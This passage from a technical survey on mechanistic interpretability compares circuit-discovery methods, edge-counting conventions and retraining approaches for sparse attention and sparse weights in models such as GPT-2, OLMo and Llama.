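The number of candidate edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges is a smaller share of a larger model. A density of 0.03 percent in CodeLlama-13B therefore doesn't mean that its circuit is smaller than one at 1 percent in GPT-2 small. The instruction circuit in CodeLlama-13B has 1,041 edges, the same number as the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, as reconstructed by Conmy and colleagues, which makes up 3.2 percent of that model's edges.

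Even for GPT-2 small alone, the number of candidates depends on the counting rule:

| What counts as an edge | Candidates | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input for all heads in a layer | 2,041 | Senthil Kumar |
| Separate query, key and value inputs for each head | 32,491 | Hanna and colleagues |
| The same, plus edges inside each head | 32,923 | Conmy and colleagues |
| A separate copy for each token position, on IOI | about 593,000 | Haklay and colleagues |

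The first two totals describe the same connections. Senthil Kumar's coarser graph has 870 edges into attention layers. The finer graph gives each of a layer's 12 heads three separate inputs, so these become 870 × 36 = 31,320, while the edges into MLPs and the logits stay the same. ACDC's graph has another 432 edges, three for each of the 144 heads, which connect a head's query, key and value to its own output. Li and Janson call these placeholders, because removing one amounts to ablating the entire head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives another total, 10,296, which equals the number of connections from earlier heads and MLPs into later heads, with one input per head.

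These differences can reverse a comparison. For subject-verb agreement in the unmodified GPT-2 small, EAP-IG kept 240 edges in Senthil Kumar's experiments and 700 in Khadka's, but those were 11.8 percent and 2.2 percent of the candidate edges, respectively. The raw counts aren't comparable either, because one edge into an attention layer in Senthil Kumar's coarser graph stands for 36 in Khadka's. Their standards of success also differed, with Senthil Kumar requiring accuracy within five percentage points of the full model's and Khadka comparing the whole distribution over next tokens.

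A small percentage of edges can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, kept the top 5 percent of edges in Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 80,000 edges when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. So the mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it combined parts of two different circuits, which could not be seen from its own scores.

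### Separating the token positions

A circuit can be very sparse in component edges and still use many attention edges, because a component edge usually covers every token position at once and a head that stays in the circuit keeps its whole attention pattern. In a 14-token sentence, the nine heads in ACDC's small IOI circuit have 945 attention edges, and the search doesn't try to cut any of them individually. With 512 tokens, the same heads would have almost 1.2 million.

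Combining positions also hides how information moves between them. Conmy and colleagues separated the main positions when they studied prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which should continue with "she". In the resulting circuit, two heads move information from the name to the word "is", an MLP in a middle layer processes it there, and two later heads move it to the end of the sentence. If the positions were combined, the graph would show that these components are connected but not that the information passes through "is".

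Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that adding an edge's scores across positions can also distort the results. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another has a total of zero, so a search may discard it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions outranks one that scores 6 at a single position, although the second has the larger effect at any one position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared a ranking that allows scores to cancel with one that doesn't. About 17 percent of the top 1 percent of edges differed between the two rankings, compared with 4 percent when they applied the same ranking to different samples of prompts.

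Their method, PEAP, scores each component edge separately at each position and adds attention edges to the graph, which puts both kinds of edge in a single circuit. To score an attention edge, it replaces the query, key or value at one position with the one from the matched prompt, recalculates the head's output at the position that reads it, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient there. Adding these edges and positions enlarges the search to about 593,000 candidates for GPT-2 small on IOI and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

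Prompts of different lengths need an extra step, because their positions don't line up. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had a language model propose and apply the labels, which worked well when they gave it information about which tokens most affected the predictions. Without that information, it put all four digits of the start year in one span, and the smaller circuits for the greater-than task were less faithful. The task depends on the last two digits, so they need their own span.

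The position-aware circuits agreed with the full model's top prediction at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits on all the tasks and models tested. On greater-than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because an ordinary circuit has to keep a copy of each edge at every position. But the method is designed to remove unnecessary copies, and most of them were unnecessary, which the usual edge count doesn't show.

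### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark *MIB* tests methods over a range of circuit sizes and uses the area under the faithfulness curve, because a method can look good at one size and poor at another. It covers four tasks and five models. Gradient-based scores and learned masks did best at finding circuits, and EAP-IG was generally the strongest, according to Senthil Kumar. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results in a later competition based on the benchmark from combining several methods and from discarding components with unstable effects.

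*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses EAP, a fast method, to discard the least promising edges, then runs the more careful Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 6 percent of the edges kept, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and the KL divergence was practically the same (0.188 versus 0.190). The hybrid circuit also kept the S-Inhibition Heads, some of which EAP alone had dropped because their individual scores were low. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, so the gain in larger models is unknown.

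Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a single pruning policy on variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. The aim is to avoid starting a new search for each task. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step it can cut up to 30 edges, cut all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. The reward favours small circuits but falls steeply if faithfulness drops below a target.

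The table shows how many edges each method needed for a faithfulness of about 0.9 in GPT-2 small, with scores that fell short in brackets. The policy was not originally trained on the last four tasks, but it received brief extra training on each.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring completion | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
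| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Statements with opposite truth values | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC, the oldest method here, found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of Khadka's ten tasks, using about 3,400 to 20,000 runs of the model per task. Its IOI circuit is far smaller than the one that did badly in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, but Khadka used only 20 pairs of prompts per task and one sentence frame per variant. The learned policy needs about 2,500 runs per task, but its original training took about 600,000 runs and each new task takes another 40,000 of training, so it doesn't yet save computation.

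Estimates of circuit size can also depend heavily on the search method. EAP-IG needed barely more edges than ACDC for greater-than, but over ten times as many for statements with opposite truth values. Khadka attributes the larger circuits to a weak correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the true effects of edges. Hanna and colleagues, however, found a correlation above 0.8, although EAP-IG identified the most important edges better than EAP only among roughly the top 50. EAP-IG may therefore find the few edges with the largest effects but misrank many others that a circuit needs.

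This matters most for induction, which Khadka had to leave out. A faithful circuit was possible only when the candidate set included about 16,000 edges, half of those in the model. GPT-2 small may spread induction over a large part of its graph, or EAP-IG may have ranked a few necessary edges very low. The result therefore doesn't establish a minimum number of edges for induction.

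## Retraining a model to use few attention edges

Searching a frozen model can only find sparse paths that its existing weights support. The alternative is to retrain the model to predict text well while using as few attention edges as possible.

### Pruning first and retraining afterwards

Rugina, Dangovski and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks*, tried an early form of this, which they call Attention Pruning:

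1. Train a transformer in the usual way.
2. For every head, average the attention weights over the whole training set. This gives one number for each pair of positions, for example for position 9 reading from position 4.
3. In each layer, block the p percent of pairs with the lowest averages by score masking.
4. Train the model again with the mask in place.

They measured the effect on text prediction using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 24 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia articles, their model's perplexity rose from 24.2 to 25.1 with 80 percent of the pairs pruned, and to 26.0 with 90 percent pruned, an increase of 7.7 percent.

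The real cut was probably a little smaller than that. Pruning 20 percent of the pairs left the perplexity unchanged to three decimal places, which suggests that the first pairs removed were those in which a token would attend to a later one. A next-token model never uses these pairs, so their average weight is zero. They make up about a quarter of the pairs in this model, which attends to the current stretch of text and an equally long stretch before it. If the percentages include them, pruning 90 percent of the pairs leaves about 13 percent of the usable ones.

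Performance dropped much more on translation. Pruning 80 percent of all attention lowered the German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 34.9 to 5.0. Nearly all of the loss came from pruning cross-attention, which connects the part of the model that generates the translation to the source sentence. Pruning 80 percent of cross-attention alone gave a score of 6.4, while pruning the same share of attention within the source sentence gave 33.7.

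The mask blocks the same positions in every sentence, but the source word that matters for the ninth word of a translation can be almost anywhere in the source sentence. So the collapse doesn't show that cross-attention needs many edges for any one sentence. A method that chose the edges separately for each sentence might need very few.

### A gate on every edge

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) introduced such a method for world models, which predict how the objects in a scene will move. Draye and colleagues then adapted it to language models in a study that first appeared in December 2025 as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The 2026 revision added a larger model and new circuit experiments.

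The method gives each attention edge a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). For a query at position i and a key at position j, the gate is a random draw:

A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i·k_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The gate is open with probability σ(q_i·k_j), so a large positive dot product almost always opens it and a large negative one almost always closes it. The head then computes

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

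where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Because the gate acts after the softmax, closing it amounts to zero ablation of the edge. If every gate in a head is closed, the head outputs nothing. An ordinary head can't do this, since its weights must sum to one.

Suppose a query's dot products with three keys are 16, 8 and 0, and d is 64, as in GPT-2 small. Dividing by √64 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gates open with probabilities of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.50, so the expected number of open edges is 2.5. Suppose training then lowers all three dot products by 12. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights stay the same. But the gate probabilities fall to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, and the expected number of open edges falls to 1.0. Training can therefore close most of a head's edges without changing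 which tokens get the most weight.

A closed gate blocks the token's value completely, but the token can still have a slight influence because its key contributes to the softmax denominator. A different key would therefore change the weights on the open edges.

A gate jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses the hard value to run the model and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The gates use the head's existing queries and keys. They need no new weights, so a pretrained model can go straight into the new architecture. The random gates disturb the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovered within a small number of training steps. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026), which uses this gating method to train game-playing agents, gives the gates their own queries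 and keys.

### The fewest edges at a fixed loss

The aim of training is to

minimise Σ_ℓ E|A_ℓ| subject to CE ≤ τ

Here E|A_ℓ| is the expected number of open edges in layer ℓ, which is the sum of σ(q_i·k_j) over all its edges. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token, and τ is a target close to the original model's loss. To solve this, Draye and colleagues combine the two parts in one expression:

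max over λ, min over θ of Σ_ℓ E|A_ℓ| + λ(CE − τ)

Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights θ to lower the expression and adjusting λ to raise it. λ grows while the loss is above the target, so accurate prediction counts for more, and shrinks when the loss falls below it, so closing gates counts for more. Lei and colleagues had adopted this scheme because a fixed penalty was hard to set and, if too strong, made the model close every connection.

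Unlike top-k selection, this approach lets one head read from many tokens while another stays silent.

There is an important difference between the two versions. Lei and colleagues penalise paths through the whole model, while Draye and colleagues penalise the edges in each layer. To count paths, SPARTAN multiplies the gate matrices of successive layers, after adding the identity matrix I to each because a token also keeps its own information from one layer to the next:

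(A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

Entry (i, j) of the product is the number of routes from token j to token i. Suppose one token reads from three earlier tokens in layer 1, and three later tokens read from it in layer 2. These six edges create 15 routes between different tokens: three through layer 1 alone, three through layer 2 alone and nine through both. If the three later tokens instead read from a token that had read nothing in layer 1, there would be only six routes. A penalty on edges is the same in both cases, so a language model with few open edges may still have many routes.

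### What the retrained models lose

Draye and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 small for 1.2 million steps on texts of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they kept the original weights fixed and trained smaller matrices that are added to them, a common way to save memory. They trained these for 400,000 steps on texts of 512 tokens. Training on a single GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

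GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention edges with a loss target of 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 for the original model. OLMo kept 0.44 percent with a target of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these increases of 0.02 and 0.04 raise perplexity by about 2 percent for GPT-2 and 4 percent for OLMo.

For GPT-2, the comparison probably understates how much sparsity hurts performance. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, and the retraining used OpenWebText, a public imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers GPT-2's loss on longer texts from about 3.11 to 2.85, so a dense model with the same extra training would have been a stricter baseline. If such training also lowered the dense model's loss by 0.26 at 64 tokens, the true gap would be 0.28, and the sparse model's perplexity would be about 32 percent higher than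 the dense model's. This matters less for OLMo, which Draye and colleagues retrained on the kind of text it was originally trained on.

An average can also hide a large increase in loss on a few tokens. If all of OLMo's 0.04 rise in loss came from 1 percent of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 4, and the model would give the correct token about 1/55 of its former probability. Tokens that depend on an unusual or distant part of the text would be most likely to be affected. However, the sparse OLMo scored close to the original on several standard benchmarks, which is some evidence against such a large increase on a few tokens.

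### How many edges each query keeps

The percentages are easier to judge when converted to edges per query. If the candidates are the n(n+1)/2 edges that a next-token model allows, a query can read from (n+1)/2 tokens on average, including itself. Multiplying this average by the density gives the average number of open edges per query in each head. The last column of the table shows the density if every query kept exactly one edge.

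| Model | Tokens | Edges kept | Open edges per query, per head | Density at one edge per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 | 3.08% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 | 0.39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 16 | 0.02% |

If the percentages instead refer to the full n × n matrix, including the edges to later tokens, about twice as many edges are open.

In a typical GPT-2 head, the typical query has no open edges. If a head opened at most one edge per query, it would be active at only about one position in 14. Across the model's 144 heads, each token would still have about 10 open edges. In the first version of the study, Draye and colleagues pointed out that their models used fewer edges than top-1 selection, which must keep one per query. This is true at 64 tokens, but the sparse OLMo uses slightly more than one edge per query at 512 tokens, and Llama uses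 about 16 at 8,192 tokens.

The Llama figure isn't obviously sparser than the 10 to 15 keys per query that Synk and colleagues found were enough for unmodified Llama models on shorter prompts. But those models could first process the prompt with full attention, whereas the gates limit what every token can attend to, including tokens in the prompt.

The Llama experiment also has the fairest baseline, because Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens of long documents. They tested how well both could find a planted fact and a hidden pass key in long texts.

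| Task | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Pass key retrieval | 92.5% | 92.2% |

The sparse model could still find information in a long text, but retrieval is the easiest case for sparse attention. Nobody has tested the gated Llama on a task that needs many more edges, such as finding the most common words in a text. Draye and colleagues describe their long-text results as preliminary.

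### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues wanted sparse attention mainly because it might make a model easier to understand. They illustrate this with a tiny two-layer transformer that adds two-digit numbers. Trained normally, the model gets the sums right but spreads information about each digit over all the positions. When it is trained with a penalty on edges, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits being added. This happens in the first layer, and in the second layer it attends to the carry only if there is one.

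To see whether the same happens in language models, they ranked the attention heads by patching each one between a prompt and an altered version of it. They then silenced all but the top-ranked heads and counted how many were needed to recover 90 percent of the model's logit difference. On the copying prompt, this number fell after retraining from 61 to 9, or from 42 to 6 percent of GPT-2's heads. Most of the remaining heads had a clean induction pattern, in which each token attended to a single position a fixed distance back.

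They repeated the test on the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2, and on docstring completion and a longer version of IOI in OLMo. They also counted attention edges and measured how many heads and edges carry information between features, a type of unit explained below.

| What they counted | Reduction after retraining |
|---|---|
| Heads for 90% of the logit difference | 1.4 to 4.5 times |
| Attention edges for 90% of the logit difference | 5.4 to 97 times |
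| Heads for 90% of the links between features | 3.4 times |
| Attention edges for 90% of the links between features | 16.1 times |

The number of edges fell far more than the number of heads, and on one task most of the heads remained. A penalty that counts edges should have this effect, since it is only slightly larger for a head with one open edge than for a head with none.

Retraining removed a smaller proportion of edges from the circuits than from the model as a whole. If the test prompts are as sparse as general text, GPT-2 has about 455 times fewer open edges after retraining, and OLMo about 227 times fewer. The largest reduction in a circuit was 97 times. The difference fits the evidence from frozen models that these tasks already depended on a small share of the edges.

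A better search might also find smaller dense circuits. Ranking heads one at a time ignores how they work together. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, for example, has only 26 heads. If retraining mainly makes the important heads easier to rank, a careful search would narrow the gap in circuit size. Retraining would still be useful to researchers, but its smaller circuits would be weaker evidence about how much computation the task needs.

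The ablation rule also complicates the comparison between the dense and sparse models. In the first version of the study, Draye and colleagues replaced silenced heads with their mean activation when testing the dense model, but with zero when testing the sparse one. Zero is a natural choice for the sparse model because many of its heads output nothing anyway, but using different rules means that the two models' circuit scores measure slightly different things.

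### Following one edge

The measurements of links between features use cross-layer transcoders. These networks imitate a model's MLPs using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as words about size. An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature affects later ones. If two features are at different token positions, the effect must pass through attention, and blocking an attention edge shows how much of the effect that edge carries. Edges with closed gates carry none of it, so they don't need to be tested. Skipping them reduced the computation for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

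In one example, the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five edges, in five late-layer heads, carry 80 percent of the effect of the features for "large" on the answer. All five run directly from the last position to "large". In the dense model, more than 40 heads carry the same share.

All five heads attend to the word "large", but for at least one of them, the vector at that position contains information about more than that word. Some of the features that make this head attend there respond to opposition and occur at the word "opposite", two positions earlier. Their information must have reached "large" through earlier edges, so the late edge reads a vector that already combines the two words. A short list of open edges therefore shows which positions the model reads from, but not what information those positions hold. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*,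 Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between an input word and the model's internal vector at the same position in three text classification tasks, with or without sparse attention.

The graphs are also incomplete, because the transcoders' features account for a little over 80 percent of the computation by the usual score. The comparison covers only ten graphs.

### Whether the original model was already sparse

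Barez and colleagues take the small change in performance as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The original model may not have used most of its edges, or it may have used them but been able to learn to do without them. The retraining experiment supports the second explanation. In the first version of the study, the original models' loss rose substantially when Draye and colleagues kept only the top-weighted edges, so these models did depend on the other edges, at least without time to adapt.

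Draye and colleagues also compared GPT-2 before and after retraining, and found that 40 to 50 percent of the top-ranked heads were the same on IOI and greater-than. Whether this overlap exceeds chance depends on how many heads they compared. Two random sets of 10 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 7 percent on average, while two random sets of 60 would share about 42 percent.

To compare individual edges, Draye and colleagues matched each sparse head with the same head in the original model and compared its open edges with an equal number of the original head's highest attention weights. Over 300 texts, 5 to 10 percent of the edges were the same, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. With so little overlap, retraining clearly did more than remove the original's unimportant edges. Draye and colleagues conclude that it keeps part of the original structure but reorganises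 the computation into new paths.

But the edge comparison may exaggerate the difference. From the middle layers onwards, the original GPT-2 puts much of its attention on the first token, which serves as an attention sink. The sparse model largely stops doing this after the first three layers, and from layer 5 its attention to the first token is close to zero. A silent head doesn't need a sink, and the penalty discourages edges that contribute almost nothing. The original's highest weights therefore include many sink edges that the sparse model has dropped. Ranking the original's edges by contribution instead of weight would better show how many useful connections survived.

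The results show that retraining can turn the original model into one with very few open edges, but not that the original already relied on so few. Training for 1.2 million steps is long enough for GPT-2 to learn a different way to do the same tasks. The penalty also applies only to attention, so the MLPs can do more of the computation, and each remaining edge can carry more information than before.

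Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, make the stronger claim that models with full attention are already intrinsically sparse. They convert such models to sparse attention within about a hundred training steps, and report that only a small subset of heads needs to process the whole of a long text. Such short training is better evidence about the original model because the weights have less time to change. But Zhou and colleagues study long texts, where a head can ignore nearly all the tokens and still read from many. Their claim is compatible with the finding that GPT-2 needs most of its edges at 64 tokens unless it is retrained.

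Sparse training can recover real structure, as Lei and colleagues showed in simulated worlds where they knew which objects affected which. In a version of the game Pong, the connections their model learned differed from the true ones by 1.5 edges on average. An ordinary transformer's differed by 6.4 edges, even with the best possible threshold for deciding which attention weights to count. In a physics simulation, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. The sparse model predicted both worlds at least as well as the ordinary one. But the structure it recovered was in the data and doesn't depend on the model. The method doesn't reward a language model for preserving the way it computed an answer before retraining.

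### Short texts and simple tasks

Most of this evidence comes from texts far shorter than the models can handle. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens and OLMo 2,048, but the retraining used texts of 64 and 512 tokens, respectively. A model that sees only 64 tokens never has to connect distant passages, so it needs few edges for that purpose to meet the loss target. Draye and colleagues chose short texts partly to save computation, and note that circuit research usually uses short prompts anyway.

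The circuit tasks are also narrow. Copying, IOI and docstring completion all require the model to find one item and repeat it, and greater-than depends mainly on a single two-digit number. Such tasks suit sparse attention, and Draye and colleagues leave tasks that need dense or long-range attention for future work. They also leave open whether applying the penalty from the start of training would produce the same circuits as retraining or simpler ones.

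## Retraining for smaller circuits and sparser weights

Draye and colleagues' penalty applies only to attention edges and isn't specific to any task. Two other training methods target different connections. Circuit Condensation shrinks the set of component edges that a trained model needs for one chosen task. Weight-sparse training builds a new model in which almost every weight is zero.

### Cutting and repairing in turn

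Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation starts from a trained model with all its component edges and a set of matched prompt pairs for one task. As with OLMo-7B, the original weights stay fixed, and all the learning happens in small added matrices, called an adapter. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by importance with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30 percent by interchange ablation.
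3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. Test the result on separate prompts. If it passes, keep the cut. If it fails, restore the previous edges and adapter and try a smaller cut, down to 5 percent.

The aim is to

minimise |C| subject to acc(C, θ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05 and PPL(θ)/PPL_original ≤ 1.05

where |C| is the number of edges kept, θ is the adapter, acc is accuracy on the task and PPL is perplexity on 320 prompts of code, mathematics and prose. The adapted model must also meet the accuracy limit with all its edges open.

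Step 3 uses the original model's probabilities as the target because an adapter trained on the correct answers could relearn the task through the remaining edges. Copying the original's full distribution, including its mistakes, makes this less likely. But it constrains only the outputs, so the computation behind them can still change.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Senthil Kumar tested IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and docstring completion on eight models, from GPT-2 small to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, with three random seeds each. The condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model in 30 of the 32 task-model pairs, by a factor of 8.1 on average. For IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit had 58 of the 2,041 candidate component edges, while an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model had 256.

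The size of the reduction varied widely between tasks. Circuits shrank about 18-fold for IOI and induction, but only 5.1-fold for agreement and 2.7-fold for docstring completion. On docstring completion, accuracy was often still perfect when the perplexity limit stopped further cuts. This limit rarely stopped cuts in the two Gemma models, and some of their circuits ended up with only three edges. Excluding the Gemma models, the average reduction is 5.8-fold.

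Most of the reduction in circuit size comes from changing the weights. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task followed by EAP-IG gave circuits 4.7 times larger. Training the adapter without cutting any edges left importance spread over about as many edges as before, so the reduction requires both training the adapter and cutting edges.

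However, the procedure doesn't find the smallest circuit that training could produce. Senthil Kumar also trained the adapter and the on-off switches for all edges together. Joint training met the accuracy and perplexity limits in only 12 of the 32 combinations, but in five of those it produced a smaller circuit than the condensed one. For IOI in GPT-2, the circuit had 5 edges instead of 58. The size of a retrained circuit therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

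### Tests that a small circuit makes possible

In a complement test, Senthil Kumar removed each condensed circuit from its adapted model and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random edges.

| Task | Accuracy, all edges open | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
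| Docstring completion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on IOI and agreement, so removing the IOI circuit leaves the model at chance. Scores can fall below chance because the cut edges carry values from the partner prompt, which has a different correct answer. In the IOI partner prompts, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated name, so these prompts favour neither candidate.

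Small circuits also allow an exhaustive search for unnecessary edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, few enough to test one by one, whereas a circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. In 11 of them, no smaller subset was accurate enough. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough. These 19 circuits are not a representative sample, since none comes from the agreement task and all 12 from induction and docstring completion are in Gemma models. The 11 circuits that could not be reduced are minimal only for the weights as trained, and further training might allow smaller ones.

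A minimal circuit can still be hard to understand one edge at a time. Senthil Kumar cut every pair of edges in the circuits from 48 runs and compared the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. Every circuit had interacting pairs. In 87 percent of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. For example, if information has to pass through two edges in a row, cutting either one loses all of it and cutting both loses no more, so adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice.

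### Whether the circuit still describes the original model

The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of test prompts. The median KL divergence between their next-token distributions was 0.215. If the original model were certain of a token, that divergence would mean the circuit gave the token a probability of about 81 percent.

The larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model contained a median of 100 percent of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. Condensation therefore mostly keeps edges that already seemed important, although the adapter may have changed what they carry.

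For IOI, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed GPT-2 circuit with the one Wang and colleagues had published. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in the published circuit. Another test replaced the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads with the one from another prompt. The answer changed as the published account predicts in 93 percent of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit follows the published mechanism more closely, perhaps because GPT-2 had other routes that condensation removed. This makes the circuit easier to explain but a less complete description of the original model.

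Senthil Kumar also used the circuits to predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, against 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original model. The original model's full-sized circuits scored 0.981. A condensed circuit therefore describes the original model better than one of the same size taken from that model, but less well than a full-sized one.

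Retraining also has side effects. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles not used in the training, rose by a median of 9 percent and by about 70 percent in the worst case, even though every accepted model had met the 5 percent limit on the other prompts. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The edge count also excludes the adapter and all computation inside the remaining heads and MLPs, so some of the computation may have moved there.

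### Models with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models at OpenAI with very few nonzero weights. A weight is a fixed number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, whereas the model recalculates the strength of each attention edge for every text. Making the weights sparse therefore doesn't make the attention edges sparse, or vice versa. The retrained GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues has few open attention edges but dense weight matrices, while a head with only a few nonzero weights can still read from every token.

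Sparse weights also don't force units to be inactive. A short note titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* separates models whose units are rarely active from models whose units have few connections. Zeroing weights guarantees few connections, as long as one takes the model's own neurons and residual channels as the units. (A residual channel is one of the numbers in the residual stream.)

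Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they steadily lowered the share of weights they kept from 100 percent to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where units read or write. They could widen the model without adding nonzero weights, which gave it more units with fewer connections each.

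They then looked for circuits on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Each circuit consists of single neurons, residual channels and attention channels (single numbers in a query, key or value), joined by nonzero weights. This is much finer than a graph of component edges, where one edge into a head can stand for thousands of weights. The pruning method resembles Edge Pruning, but it trains switches for units instead of edges, lowers the task loss while keeping few units, and uses mean ablation, which replaces a removed unit's activation with its average over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

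### Two circuits small enough to draw

In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 weights:

1. In the first layer, the MLP produces two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
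3. The head's query at the last token is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening quote whatever lies in between.
4. It copies the second signal to the last token, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that these 9 are enough for the task and that deleting them makes the model fail.

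Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. One head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head produces two closing brackets if this average is high enough. The first head uses very few weights but every attention edge available to it.

This account predicts two mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average, because 2 opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1 and 2 among 200 give 0.01. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. Gao and colleagues found both mistakes, and the first occurred in the full, unpruned model. This is stronger evidence for the account than the pruned circuit's low loss, because the circuit predicted how the original model would behave on new inputs.

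### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Removing the circuits from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, for both training and use. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered across a matrix. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems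 in late 2026.

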